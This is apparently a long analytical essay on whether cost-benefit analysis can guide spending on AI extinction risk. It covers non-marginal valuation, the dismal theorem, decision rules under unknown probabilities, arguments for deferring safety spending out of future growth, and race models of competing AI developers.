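Charles Jones ends his 2025 paper by asking whether governments should tax the chips that AI companies use and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax could both slow AI development and fund the research. Anthropic would be among the companies paying it. Jones has since joined Anthropic's research arm, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* (2026).

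## Whether cost-benefit analysis remains valid

Governments use cost-benefit analysis mostly for projects such as roads, dams and car safety rules. An analyst estimates each effect of a project, converts it into money and recommends the project if the gains exceed the costs. The method works well when the project is small compared with the economy, the possible losses are limited and past records show how often things go wrong. None of these conditions holds for an AI catastrophe, so this section examines where the method fails and whether a more careful version would still work.

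### Large changes

Jones values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000. The same calculation would value avoiding a 50 percent risk at $5 million per person. Most people could not pay that much even if they gave up everything. For example, a 40-year-old who consumes $40,000 a year for another 40 years will consume only $1.6 million in total.

The $10 million figure comes from small risks, and people who pay to remove a small risk remain about as rich as before. Paying to remove a large risk makes them much poorer, and each further dollar becomes harder to give up. To find what they would really pay, we can compare total welfare in the two cases. If someone faces a chance p of dying now, the largest share of consumption z that they would give up for life to remove the risk satisfies

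u((1−z)C) = (1−p) × u(C).

The following table applies this formula to the 40-year-old, with the utility function set so that a life is worth $10 million when the risk is small:

| Risk removed | Multiplying by $10 million | Comparing total welfare, θ = 1 | Comparing total welfare, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $9,970 | $9,940 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $97,000 | $94,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $744,000 | $615,000 |
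| 50% | $5 million | $1.53 million | $1.21 million |

Multiplication is accurate to within about 6 percent for a 1 percent risk, so it causes little error in Jones's baseline. For a 50 percent risk, it overstates the payment by a factor of three or four.

The value placed on avoiding a large risk also depends on whether people pay to remove it or are paid to accept it. With θ = 2, the same person would pay $94,000 to remove a 1 percent risk and would want $108,000 to accept one. For a 10 percent risk, the sums are $615,000 and $3.6 million. Above about 14 percent, no sum would be enough, because welfare has a ceiling. Analysts doing a cost-benefit analysis of a large risk therefore have to decide first whether people are entitled to safety or have to buy it.

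Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, studied the same problem for projects large enough to change an economy's growth. Analysts normally discount future dollars at a yearly rate of ρ + θg, where g is the growth rate of consumption. The θg term is included because an extra dollar adds less to the welfare of richer people. Analysts take g from a forecast, but a very large project changes g itself.

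Dietz and Hepburn used DICE to evaluate a plan to hold carbon dioxide at 1.5 times its pre-industrial level for 200 years. With θ = 0.5 and a discount rate of 1 percent, the usual method's estimate of the plan's value was off by $25 trillion, or about 30 percent. With θ = 1, the plan was slightly beneficial, but the usual method gave a net loss when the growth rate came from a forecast without climate damage, as is common. They caution against putting much trust in such small net benefits, whichever method produces them.

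They also examined a dam in Laos whose construction cost about 10 percent of the country's yearly consumption. For some values of θ between 3 and 3.75, the usual method gave the wrong answer about whether to build it. Using the growth forecast without the dam could make the dam look beneficial when it was harmful. Using the forecast with the dam could lead to the opposite mistake.

The error can be far larger for transformative AI. With θ = 1.5 and ρ at 3 percent, the discount rate for dollars is 5.6 percent a year if consumption grows by 1.75 percent, and 48 percent if it grows by 30 percent. At the lower rate, the extra consumption from a safe AI has infinite value because it grows faster than the discount rate. At the higher rate, it is worth about three years of present consumption. If we instead compare total welfare with and without AI, and convert the gain into money using what an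 extra dollar adds to welfare today, it is worth about 40 years of present consumption.

The remedy, as Dietz and Hepburn recommend, is to calculate welfare along each path and compare the totals. Jones (2023) and Growiec and Prettner already do this when they calculate how much extinction risk is acceptable, so this objection does not affect those results.

### Infinite losses

Comparing total costs and benefits doesn't help if one of them is infinite. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this can easily happen when the damage from a disaster has no clear upper limit, a result he called the dismal theorem.

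The theorem concerns expected marginal utility, which is the average welfare that one more unit of consumption would add in the future. Apart from discounting, it measures how much society should give up now to guarantee one more unit later. The extra unit is worth a great deal to people made poor by a disaster, but disasters are unlikely. The average is finite only if the probability of disasters falls fast enough as they get worse.

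A simplified version needs only one line of calculus. Let c be future consumption as a fraction of today's, and suppose that for low values the chance of falling below c is a × c^k. The constant a sets how likely disasters are, and k sets how quickly worse ones become rarer. An extra unit of consumption adds c^(−θ) to welfare, so disasters contribute

∫ c^(−θ) × a × k × c^(k−1) dc = a × k × ∫ c^(k−θ−1) dc,

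with the integral running down to c = 0. It is infinite whenever k is at most θ.

To see why, suppose that θ is 2, k is 1 and a is 1 percent. Each time consumption halves, the probability also halves, but an extra unit becomes four times as valuable, so the contribution doubles. Outcomes between half of today's consumption and all of it contribute 0.01. Outcomes ten halvings lower have a probability of only about 1 in 200,000, but they contribute about 10. The sum therefore grows without limit. If k were 3, each halving would cut the contribution in half and the sum would be finite.

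Weitzman showed that limited evidence can make probability decline even more slowly. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve, but we have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations. The true curve could always be much wider than our estimate. Averaging over all the possible widths gives a curve with fat tails, meaning that probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. More data makes the tails thinner, but the average is still infinite for any θ above zero, however many observations we have.

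His main example was climate change. Drawing on 22 published studies, he estimated a 5 percent chance of more than 10 degrees of warming within about two centuries and a 1 percent chance of more than 20 degrees, but he called these estimates extremely crude. He also listed "runaway computer systems" among the threats that might deserve the same analysis, though he found climate change more worrying than the others.

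*An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) argues that Weitzman makes an important point about choosing probability distributions, but that his theorem holds only under limited conditions. In the simplified version, it fails if k is greater than θ. It can also mislead when k is slightly below θ. With θ = 2 and k = 1.5, for example, the first tiny unit of extra consumption has infinite expected value, but total expected welfare is finite, so comparing total welfare removes the infinity. When k is no greater than θ − 1, total expected welfare is infinitely negative as well.

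The economist Robert Pindyck replied in 2011 that it makes little sense for extra consumption to have unlimited value. If its value has an upper limit, its average value is finite, and a fat tail may even justify less spending than a thin one. Antony Millner found in 2013 that this kind of objection to the utility function holds up better than the other criticisms of the theorem, but that society must still decide how bad a catastrophe would be.

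Weitzman himself made the model finite by assuming that people die if consumption falls below some minimum and that death has a welfare of zero. The minimum depends on how much people value survival compared with consumption. The next table shows how much consumption society would give up to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of extinction when θ is 2. The last row is Weitzman's example, and the other two come from the same formula.

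| Value of survival, as a multiple of consumption in the same period | Share of consumption society would give up |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |

Jones's figure of 6 is for one year of life, while Weitzman's 100 is a rough estimate of the value of a whole life in years of consumption. Weitzman used 1,000 to allow for the value of civilisation. Treating the 100 as the value of one year of life would overstate what people would pay, much as Jones's mismatch of units did.

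Weitzman anticipated the objection that a finite value of survival solves the problem. He replied that it replaces the infinite result with a finite one that could be very large and would depend on a value nobody knows well. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. The table supports his concern about relying on an uncertain value, since the answer ranges from 3 to 83 percent. But it is reasonable for the answer to depend heavily on the value of survival when survival is at stake. Economists can report results for several values, which they could not do if the loss were infinite.

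The AI models covered so far already treat extinction as a finite loss, so the dismal theorem does not explain why their planners may still refuse any realistic risk.

### Infinite gains

In models of AI, the infinity is more likely to be on the side of the gains. When θ is below 1, welfare in the long run grows at (1−θ) times the growth rate of consumption. If it grows at least as fast as the planner discounts it, adding up all future years gives an infinite total. Total welfare is therefore finite only if

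ρ > (1−θ) × g.

With θ = 0.7 and growth of 30 percent, the right side is 9 percent, higher than any discount rate Growiec and Prettner consider. Without AI, growth of 1.75 percent makes the right side about 0.5 percent, so welfare is infinite only at their lowest discount rate, 0.2 percent.

This explains why some cells in their tables contain words instead of numbers. At a discount rate of 0.2 percent, welfare is infinite with or without AI, so they mark the acceptable risk of immediate extinction as "not defined". At 3 percent, welfare is infinite only with AI, so their planner accepted any risk short of certainty. The acceptable risk changes abruptly with growth. At the same discount rate, it is 40 percent if AI brings growth of 5 percent a year, but there is no limit short of certainty if AI brings 10 percent.

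Infinite welfare also makes it impossible to put a value on safety. If surviving has infinite value, a 10 percent chance of survival has the same infinite expected value as a 90 percent chance. The planner would then have no reason to spend anything on making the AI safer, a conclusion few people would accept.

One reply is that growth of 30 percent a year cannot last forever. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that infinite output in a finite time is physically impossible, although they still let growth continue at a constant rate. If growth eventually stops, welfare becomes finite. To see how much this helps, we can suppose that consumption with AI grows by 30 percent a year for a limited time and then stays constant, while consumption without AI continues to grow at 1.75 percent. We use θ = 0.7, a discount rate of 3 percent and Jones's value for a year of life.

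| Years of 30% growth | Final consumption (today = 1) | Acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 62% |
| 50 | 3 million | 93% |
| 100 | 10 trillion | 99.7% |

The results can now be compared, but they depend on how long the growth lasts and how much people would enjoy being trillions of times richer. Nobody has evidence about the second, because economists estimate θ from the choices of people whose incomes differ by far less.

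If θ is above 1 and population is constant, any positive discount rate makes welfare finite. Total welfare can still be infinite if the planner adds up everyone's welfare and the population grows faster than the discount rate, for example at 0.5 percent a year with a discount rate of 0.2 percent. Modelers can avoid this by limiting population growth in the model, which is physically reasonable anyway.

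### Several catastrophes at once

The analysis so far has assumed that society faces only one threat, but governments also worry about pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Martin and Pindyck (2015) argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that governments cannot judge policies against these threats one at a time. Even if the benefit of averting each catastrophe exceeds the cost, it may be wrong to avert them all.

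Suppose there are two unrelated threats, each with a 5 percent chance of causing extinction now. Society can remove either threat by giving up 20 percent of today's consumption permanently. If θ is 2 and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, yearly welfare is 7 − 1/C, and we multiply it by the chance of survival:

| Policy | Consumption | Chance of survival | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
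| Remove neither | 1 | 90.25% | 5.42 |
| Remove one | 0.8 | 95% | 5.46 |
| Remove both | 0.6 | 100% | 5.33 |

Either policy is worthwhile alone, but society should not adopt both. The second policy improves the chance of survival about as much as the first, but it takes a fifth of today's consumption from people who have already given up a fifth. An agency that looked only at AI and another that looked only at pandemics could each make a sound recommendation, but a government that followed both recommendations would make people worse off.

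Threats can also interact in the opposite way, so that removing one raises the value of removing others. Suppose that AI creates an extinction hazard of 2 percent a year and pandemics one of 0.2 percent, that the discount rate is 0.2 percent, and that removing the pandemic hazard would cost 40 percent of consumption. While the AI hazard remains, removing the pandemic hazard would lower total welfare from 250 to 242, because humanity would probably not survive long enough to benefit. But if society first made AI safe at little cost, removing the pandemic hazard would raise total welfare from 1,500 to about 2,670.

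According to *Which catastrophes should be averted?*, a summary by Mapping Ignorance, Martin and Pindyck applied their method to viruses, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes, but not to AI. The best set of threats to avert depends in a complicated way on risk aversion and patience.

This problem is serious only when protection is expensive. Shulman and Thornley's plan costs only about 0.13 percent of US output, so paying for one part of it hardly reduces what people have left to pay for the next. By contrast, if society were willing to give up a third of its consumption to avoid each threat on Weitzman's list, paying that much for three of them would leave it with nothing. A government can avoid this by comparing combinations of policies. Seven threats give only 128 combinations, so the main difficulty is estimating what each policy costs and achieves.

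### When nobody knows the probabilities

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction run from less than 0.01 percent to more than 95 percent. To examine where they come from, Growiec and Prettner divide the question into four: whether transformative AI arrives (p₁), whether it takes over economic decisions (p₂), whether its goals are harmful from the start (p₃) and, if they are not, whether it later goes wrong and cannot be corrected (p₄). The probability of catastrophe is then

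p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1−p₃) × p₄.

If the answer to each question is 50 percent, the total is 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the separate parts, so they made up illustrative ones.

A single risk figure does not show how much the possible gains differ. If each part has a 50 percent probability, the chance of a safe economy run by AI is only 6 percent. Another illustration has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and a 65 percent chance of a safe AI-run economy. A planner would find the second much more attractive, although the risks are similar.

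Suppose the planner believes the chance of extinction from a new AI is either 1 percent or 50 percent. Safety work would halve that chance and cost 5 percent of consumption forever. The next table uses the earlier assumptions of θ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent, growth of 30 percent with AI and 1.75 percent without it, and a year of life worth six years of consumption.

| Choice | Welfare if the risk is 1% | Welfare if the risk is 50% |
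|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| AI without safety work | 63.3 | 31.9 |
| AI with safety work | 63.5 | 47.9 |

All the models so far use the *expected utility* rule, in which the planner gives each possibility a probability and chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities. In this example, the planner should build the AI with safety work unless the chance that the higher figure is correct exceeds about 62 percent. The best argument for the rule is that it uses all the evidence, including weak evidence, and treats different decisions consistently. It also lets people see which probability would change the decision. Its main drawback is that someone has to supply the probabilities, and people can mistake a guess for a measurement once it is in the formula.

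A planner who is unsure of the yearly hazard should average the chances of survival, not the hazards. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent. The average hazard is about 5 percent, which would make the chance of surviving a century less than 1 percent. The correct chance is about 45 percent, because humanity would probably survive if the hazard were 0.1 percent.

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Here the planner would not build the AI, because 53.8 is better than 47.9 or 31.9. Maximin protects people from overconfident forecasts, which is a strong argument for it when a mistake would be permanent. But it ignores probability, so the planner would have to reject the AI even if there seemed to be only one chance in a thousand that the higher risk was correct. The result also depends on treating each level of risk as a separate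 case. If the planner looks only at final outcomes, the worst result of every option is extinction, even without AI, and maximin gives no basis for choosing between them.

*Precaution* usually means holding back a dangerous activity until there is good evidence that it is safe. Two reasons for this are that extinction, unlike delay, is irreversible, and that the developers who want to proceed are often best placed to provide the evidence. Weitzman describes his theorem as a general precautionary principle for threats with no clear limit. In his view, knowing little about an extreme disaster is a reason to take it more seriously, and ordinary expected utility theory already implies this once we account for our uncertainty about the probabilities.

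He also asks whether following the principle literally would stop all progress. The remedies for climate change that he mentions, such as nuclear power and geoengineering, have extreme risks of their own. Holding back AI could also cause deaths if AI would have improved medicine or protection against pandemics. When both acting and waiting are dangerous, the principle gives no clear answer unless we compare the dangers, which requires at least rough probabilities.

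Under *robust rules*, the planner chooses an option that performs reasonably well across all the plausible cases. One version minimises the largest possible regret, where regret is the gap in welfare between the chosen option and the one that would have been best. In the example, the largest regret is 9.7 units of welfare without AI, 21.8 with AI but no safety work, and 5.9 with both, so the planner builds the AI and pays for safety. People who disagree about the probabilities can often accept the same choice. However, the result depends on which cases and options the planner includes, and adding an option can change the ranking of the others even if nobody chooses it.

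These rules give different answers about whether to build the AI, and cost-benefit analysis cannot resolve the difference while credible estimates of the risk lie on both sides of the threshold where the answer changes. This limits the method more seriously than large changes or interacting threats do, because economists can handle those by comparing total welfare across whole combinations of policies. They can also remove infinite losses by giving survival a finite value. The method does fail when gains are infinite, because two infinite totals can't be ranked, but such gains are hard to believe, and a model that produces them needs different assumptions.

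Cost-benefit analysis can still rule out some choices when the probabilities are unknown. In the example, AI with safety work is better than AI without it at either level of risk, so none of the rules would lead to building the AI without safety work. The safety work is worth paying for if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

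## The case for paying for safety later, out of higher incomes

Safety work can be worth its cost but still not worth paying for today. If AI makes people much richer, they could pay the same amount later and hardly notice it. Economists have long made a similar argument about climate change, and the argument follows easily from the utility function that most models of AI risk use.

### Why a later dollar costs less

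In that function, giving up a dollar costs an amount of welfare proportional to C^(−θ), where C is consumption. If consumption rises tenfold and θ is 1.5, a dollar costs 10^1.5, or about 32, times less welfare than it does today. The table gives this factor for other cases:

| Consumption when people pay (today = 1) | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.2 | 9 |
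| 10 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Richer people also have more reason to protect themselves. If θ is 1.5 and a year of life is now worth six years of consumption, it will be worth about 23 after consumption rises tenfold. Each year's consumption will also be ten times larger, so the amount people would pay to remove a small risk rises about 39-fold.

Money not spent on safety now can earn a return, but this return is the same advantage as paying later out of higher incomes. In a growth model without catastrophe, people save until the interest rate r equals ρ + θg, the discount rate on future dollars. With ρ at 3 percent and growth g at 30 percent, that rate is 48 percent. Consumption then rises tenfold in less than eight years, and a dollar invested over that time becomes about 40 dollars. Because of falling marginal utility and discounting, giving up those 40 dollars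 later reduces the planner's welfare by as much as giving up one dollar today. The same sacrifice therefore buys about 40 times as many dollars of safety work later, whether people invest the dollar now or consume it and pay out of their higher income, and multiplying the two factors would count the advantage twice.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish examine the link between AI and interest rates in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. People who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. The same is true of people who expect to die soon. If m is the yearly hazard of extinction, the formula becomes

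r = ρ + m + θg.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish took the modest level of long-term interest rates as evidence that markets did not expect either outcome soon. The formula also shows why a high interest rate is not always a reason to wait. With a discount rate of 3 percent and θ at 1.5, a rate of 10.6 percent could reflect growth of about 5 percent a year and no hazard, or growth of 1.75 percent and a hazard of 5 percent. In the second case, people who waited ten years would be only 19 percent richer, and there would be a 39 percent chance that everyone had died by then.

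In climate economics, Nordhaus recommended a "ramp", a carbon price that starts fairly low and rises over time. Much of the damage from warming will come when people are probably richer, and until then ordinary investments can earn more than deep emission cuts would. Nicholas Stern, who led a climate review for the British government, called for much stronger action at once, largely because he gave future welfare almost as much weight as present welfare. But even on Nordhaus's ramp, people start paying immediately. The ramp also suits the kind of damage in his DICE model, where starting too slowly leaves people somewhat poorer but still able to tighten the policy.

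### Why richer societies put more effort into saving lives

In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) asks how economic growth should change when new technologies can save or threaten lives. In his summary for the NBER Reporter (2013), he compares the simplest version of the model to Russian roulette. Most new ideas raise consumption, but each carries a small chance of disaster. Once people are rich enough, it may be best to stop research altogether.

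The stopping point follows from the same condition as in his later work on AI. If research raises consumption by 2 percent a year and carries a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction, society should stop it once a year of life is worth 20 years of consumption. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, that happens when consumption reaches 3 times today's level if θ is 2, and 7.6 times if θ is 1.5. If θ is 1, consumption has to rise more than a millionfold. With θ at 1.5, society continues the research for about a century and accepts a total extinction risk of about 10 percent.

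Jones also modelled researchers who choose between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives, such as cancer treatments or safer transport. As society grows richer, life-saving ideas become relatively more valuable, so more researchers should work on them. In *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, a post on his blog For Our Posterity, Leopold Aschenbrenner summarises the finding as "safety is a luxury good".

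This supports the claim that richer people would choose to spend more on safety. However, Jones's planner gains safety partly by giving up growth, and the best growth rate may be well below what is feasible. A plan to fund safety out of a tenfold rise in income therefore faces the possibility that a careful society would reach that income later, or never.

### How the danger rises and falls with wealth

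Trammell and Aschenbrenner take the idea further by calculating how the risk of extinction changes over time when a planner can pay to reduce it. In the December 2024 version of their paper, the yearly hazard is

m = b × A^α × x^β.

Here A is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume, and x is the share of A that they do consume, so consumption is C = Ax. The rest goes to safety, either as direct spending or as output that society gives up by banning dangerous methods. The constant b sets the overall level of danger, α sets how fast the danger grows with technology, and β sets how strongly safety measures reduce it.

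In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. If technology doubled, society could halve x, which would keep consumption unchanged and put the whole gain into safety. The hazard would then be half its original level. Society can lower the hazard this way, without consuming less, only if β is larger than α. Otherwise it could keep getting safer only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

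The planner starts spending on safety when the welfare gained exceeds the welfare lost. Giving up 1 percent of consumption lowers welfare by 0.01 × C^(1−θ). Spending it on safety lowers the hazard m by β percent, which is worth 0.01 × β × m × v, where v is the expected welfare of the whole remaining future. When people are poor, the loss is larger than the gain, so the planner spends nothing. If θ is above 1, the loss shrinks as consumption grows, while m and v both rise. The planner therefore eventually starts spending, and the hazard begins to fall.

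Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the result an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the theory that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer. Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. It assumes 2 percent growth, a 2 percent discount rate and a θ of 1.5. The hazard from all human activities reaches 0.1 percent a year today and peaks at a little under 0.2 percent about 25 years from now. A century after the peak, safety spending takes up about 70 percent of potential consumption. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 percent. They chose the settings partly to make the curve easy to see, so the peak's date is not a forecast.

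Whether humanity can survive in the long run depends on θ. This table applies their formulas to several values, keeping the simulation's other settings:

| θ | Hazard in the long run | Is indefinite survival possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Settles at 0.3% a year | No |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1 divided by time | No |
| 1.5 | Falls by 0.4% a year | Yes |
| 2 | Falls by 0.67% a year | Yes |

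When θ is above 1, the value of the future approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, but giving up 1 percent of consumption reduces welfare by less and less. The planner therefore keeps paying for smaller and smaller reductions in the hazard. When θ is below 1, the welfare loss from that sacrifice grows as fast as the value of the future, so the planner stops reducing the hazard at a positive level. When θ equals 1, the hazard falls towards zero, but too slowly for the total hazard over time to stay finite.

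### Why faster growth can lower the total risk

In this model, the danger is a state hazard, which means that risk builds up with the time spent at each level of technology. Faster growth shortens that time and so lowers the total risk. It also brings forward the date when people are rich enough to pay for strict safety measures. Even before the extra growth arrives, a planner who expects a better future may spend more to protect it.

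If technology jumped ten years ahead today, the simulated chance of survival would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points, from 65 to nearly 66 percent. Stopping growth permanently would make an eventual catastrophe certain, because the hazard would stay above zero forever. Very slow growth could also make it certain. If technology grew in proportion to a power of time rather than exponentially, survival would be possible only if technology rose more than 32-fold each time the elapsed time doubled.

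Higher income affects safety policy much as a lower discount rate does, by leading a planner to give up more consumption to protect the future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that people who care about the long term, and who usually argue for a lower discount rate, therefore also have a reason to welcome growth.

The effect of speed is less clear for step hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the time needed for the same progress. If ζ is 1, the total danger stays the same. If experiments are more dangerous when many run at once, so that ζ is 2, the total doubles.

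A planner who responds to the danger can change this result. With the simulation's values for θ and β, a brief acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 5 and society has already begun paying for safety. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates the effect, because it assumes that each safety measure protects against every experiment under way. Testing wastewater for new diseases does this, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

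### How the model has changed since 2019

In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner, posting as leopold (2019), presented a first draft in which society divides its research between consumption and safety. The curve has the same shape, but the danger comes from producing consumer goods. According to a *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that new technology is a more plausible source of the worst dangers than consumption. In the 2024 version, technology raises the hazard directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers Thorstad's criticism.

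In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner put more weight on the growth rate that minimises risk. They find that this rate is typically above zero and add that it "may easily be high". In 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the business writer Web Smith quotes a passage that limits this claim. If experiments become more dangerous when society runs more of them at once, faster growth increases step hazard, so the safest growth rate may be finite. That rate is still above zero as long as there is any state hazard. Gan bases the split between state and step hazard on a further version from January 2026.

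Faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk until it reaches the safest rate, beyond which society has to choose between higher consumption and lower risk. For AI, this means that a finding that 2 percent growth is too slow would not imply that 30 percent is safe.

### From faster growth to later spending

Several writers have used these ideas to argue for acceleration. Aschenbrenner argues, in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), that faster growth leads people to place a higher value on life sooner, so society also moves resources to safety sooner. He writes in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

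Smith goes further and applies the argument to business and defence. "Risk is not eliminated by waiting," he writes. "It is outrun." He concludes that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. The paper does not support this conclusion for every kind of danger. In the 2024 version, complete stagnation is safest if all the danger comes from new advances, and slowing down reduces the risk if growth is already above the safest rate.

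The closest thing to an argument for deferral comes from James Pethokoukis. In *AI acceleration*, published in his newsletter Faster, please!, he quotes his own book to argue that well-governed rich countries don't need perfect foresight because they "can deploy vast resources and know-how to solve problems as they happen". This is a strong argument for problems that leave people time to respond. Pethokoukis does not propose spending nothing in the meantime, and he endorses safety measures and targeted regulation.

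Aschenbrenner gave another reason to favour growth when readers asked whether spending on safety would do more good. He replied that safety spending may help only while it lasts, whereas even one year of faster growth makes people permanently richer and so willing to spend more on safety in every later year. He added that safety research might also bring lasting improvements. If it does, early safety spending has the same advantage as early growth.

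Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulated planner spends nothing on safety until about 25 years from now. Any support this gives for waiting depends on how much the first dollars achieve. With their settings, giving up 1 percent of consumption today would lower the yearly hazard from about 0.108 to 0.105 percent, and the benefit would be worth about 45 percent of the cost. If the first dollars were two and a half times as effective, the planner would start spending today. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the long period without spending potentially unappealing, and explain that a small change to the formula could make the planner spend from the beginning, even while the hazard is still rising.

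Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show that if safety tools and policies improve on a fixed schedule, speeding up dangerous technology can lower the chance of long-term survival to zero. Advances in AI might speed up safety work too, but some of that work may need time as well as money. They caution that they assumed good policy, and that their model gives no reason to oppose strict rules on dangerous technologies.

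The time scale also matters. A reader of the 2019 draft, riceissa, noticed that in one of Aschenbrenner's graphs, faster growth raised extinction risk over the first hundred years and lowered it only later. Another reader, Alex HT, replied that if a decisive AI event comes within 50 to 100 years, the later benefits may never arrive. Trammell pointed out that most of Toby Ord's estimated risk for this century comes from technologies that do not exist yet. Trammell guessed that most of the present danger comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear weapons, so halting growth now would do little to reduce it. The case for moving quickly past present dangers is therefore weaker if the largest danger lies ahead and faster growth brings it sooner.

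### The same danger before and after the gain

A two-period example of our own shows how much the order of events matters. People consume 1 unit in the first period and 10 in the second. There is a 10 percent chance of extinction, which would reduce second-period welfare to zero. People can remove this risk completely by spending 0.1 units, a tenth of today's consumption. We set θ at 1.5, ignore discounting and assume that a year of life is worth six years of today's consumption, so welfare in each period is 8 − 2/√C.

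In one case, the danger strikes at the end of the first period, before incomes rise. In the other, it strikes just after incomes have risen, when people can already pay for protection but have not yet enjoyed their higher consumption. The possible loss is the same in both cases. The table shows total expected welfare:

| Choice | Danger before the gain | Danger after the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 12.63 | 12.63 |
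| People pay in the first period | 13.26 | 13.26 |
| People plan to pay in the second period | 12.63 | 13.36 |

Waiting is best if the danger comes after incomes rise, because spending 0.1 units on safety reduces welfare by 0.108 units in the first period and by only 0.003 in the second. If the danger comes before incomes rise, the extra income arrives too late to help, because people will already have either survived the danger or died from it.

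People who don't know whether the danger or the gain will come first should pay in the first period if they think the danger has more than a 14 percent chance of coming first. The threshold is low because waiting can save at most the 0.108 units that protection costs today, while paying too late loses a benefit of 0.737. Even if protection cost nothing later, the threshold would rise only to 15 percent, so the factor of 32 has little effect on the decision when the order is uncertain. The cost of protection today matters much more. If it were 1 percent of today's consumption instead of 10, the threshold would fall to about 1.4 percent.

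Deferral is most attractive when protection is too expensive for people today. If it cost 5 units, they could not buy it in the first period. In the second period, it would take half their consumption. They should still buy it then, because doing so would lower welfare by 0.26 units but prevent a loss of 0.74. If the danger came before the gain, they could only find cheaper protection or delay the technology that causes the danger.

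AI may also bring higher incomes and the danger at the same time. If the danger arrives when consumption has risen by only half, giving up a dollar reduces welfare 1.8 times less than it would today, rather than 32 times less. Investors who expect the boom might be able to borrow against it, but only if lenders expect to live long enough to be repaid.

### Would anyone act as the planner does?

In these models, rising incomes lead to more safety because a single planner weighs everyone's consumption against everyone's survival. Commenting on Aschenbrenner's draft, Carl Shulman objected that this is "assuming away approximately all of the problem". He argued that a world that made decisions this way would have no nuclear arsenals and would have prepared properly for Covid-19 after earlier coronavirus outbreaks. Even rich countries may take global risks because they fear conquest by a rival.

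Economists and others have studied this problem with race models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI would not cause a disaster, but more safety slows the team down. The model also includes enmity, e, which is how much worse it is for a team if a rival builds a safe AI than if the team builds one itself, as a share of the value of winning.

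Suppose the teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, on a scale where giving up all safety gains a team 1 unit. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, so its expected payoff from overtaking is s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1−e) × s. The two are equal when

s = Δ/e.

If the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up would reduce its own safety level and overtake it. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − Δ/e when the lead, Δ, is smaller than e.

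We can combine this formula with the utility function of the two-period example to see whether wealth would help. Suppose the winner of the race will consume 100 times as much as today and the leader is ahead by 0.05:

| What the losing team gets | Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's consumption | 0.055 | 10% |
| Today's consumption | 0.23 | 78% |
| An outcome as bad as death | 1 | 95% |

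Higher incomes make the race much safer if the winner shares the gains, since being extremely rich is little better for welfare than being very rich. But if each side fears that losing would mean conquest, as in Shulman's objection, greater wealth does not remove the pressure to cut corners on safety.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Adding firms to the race shifts resources towards speed and raises the danger. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though the AI they hope to build has negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago News that they do so "because other firms are racing" (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*).

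Staying in an AI race can be rational for a firm even when it expects to lose from the race. Suppose AI has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 40, and otherwise the firm that builds it gains 50. Even a firm certain to win would expect to lose 4. A firm with a one-in-five chance of winning expects to lose 20 if it stays in the race, but 24 if it drops out while the others continue at the same risk, so it stays.

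Their model also bears on the claim that greater wealth brings greater safety. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development. When there are few firms, it can also make the AI safer, because they spend part of the money on safety. Above the critical number of firms, it makes the AI more dangerous. An economic boom could therefore increase the risk if it gave more resources to an industry with too many firms.

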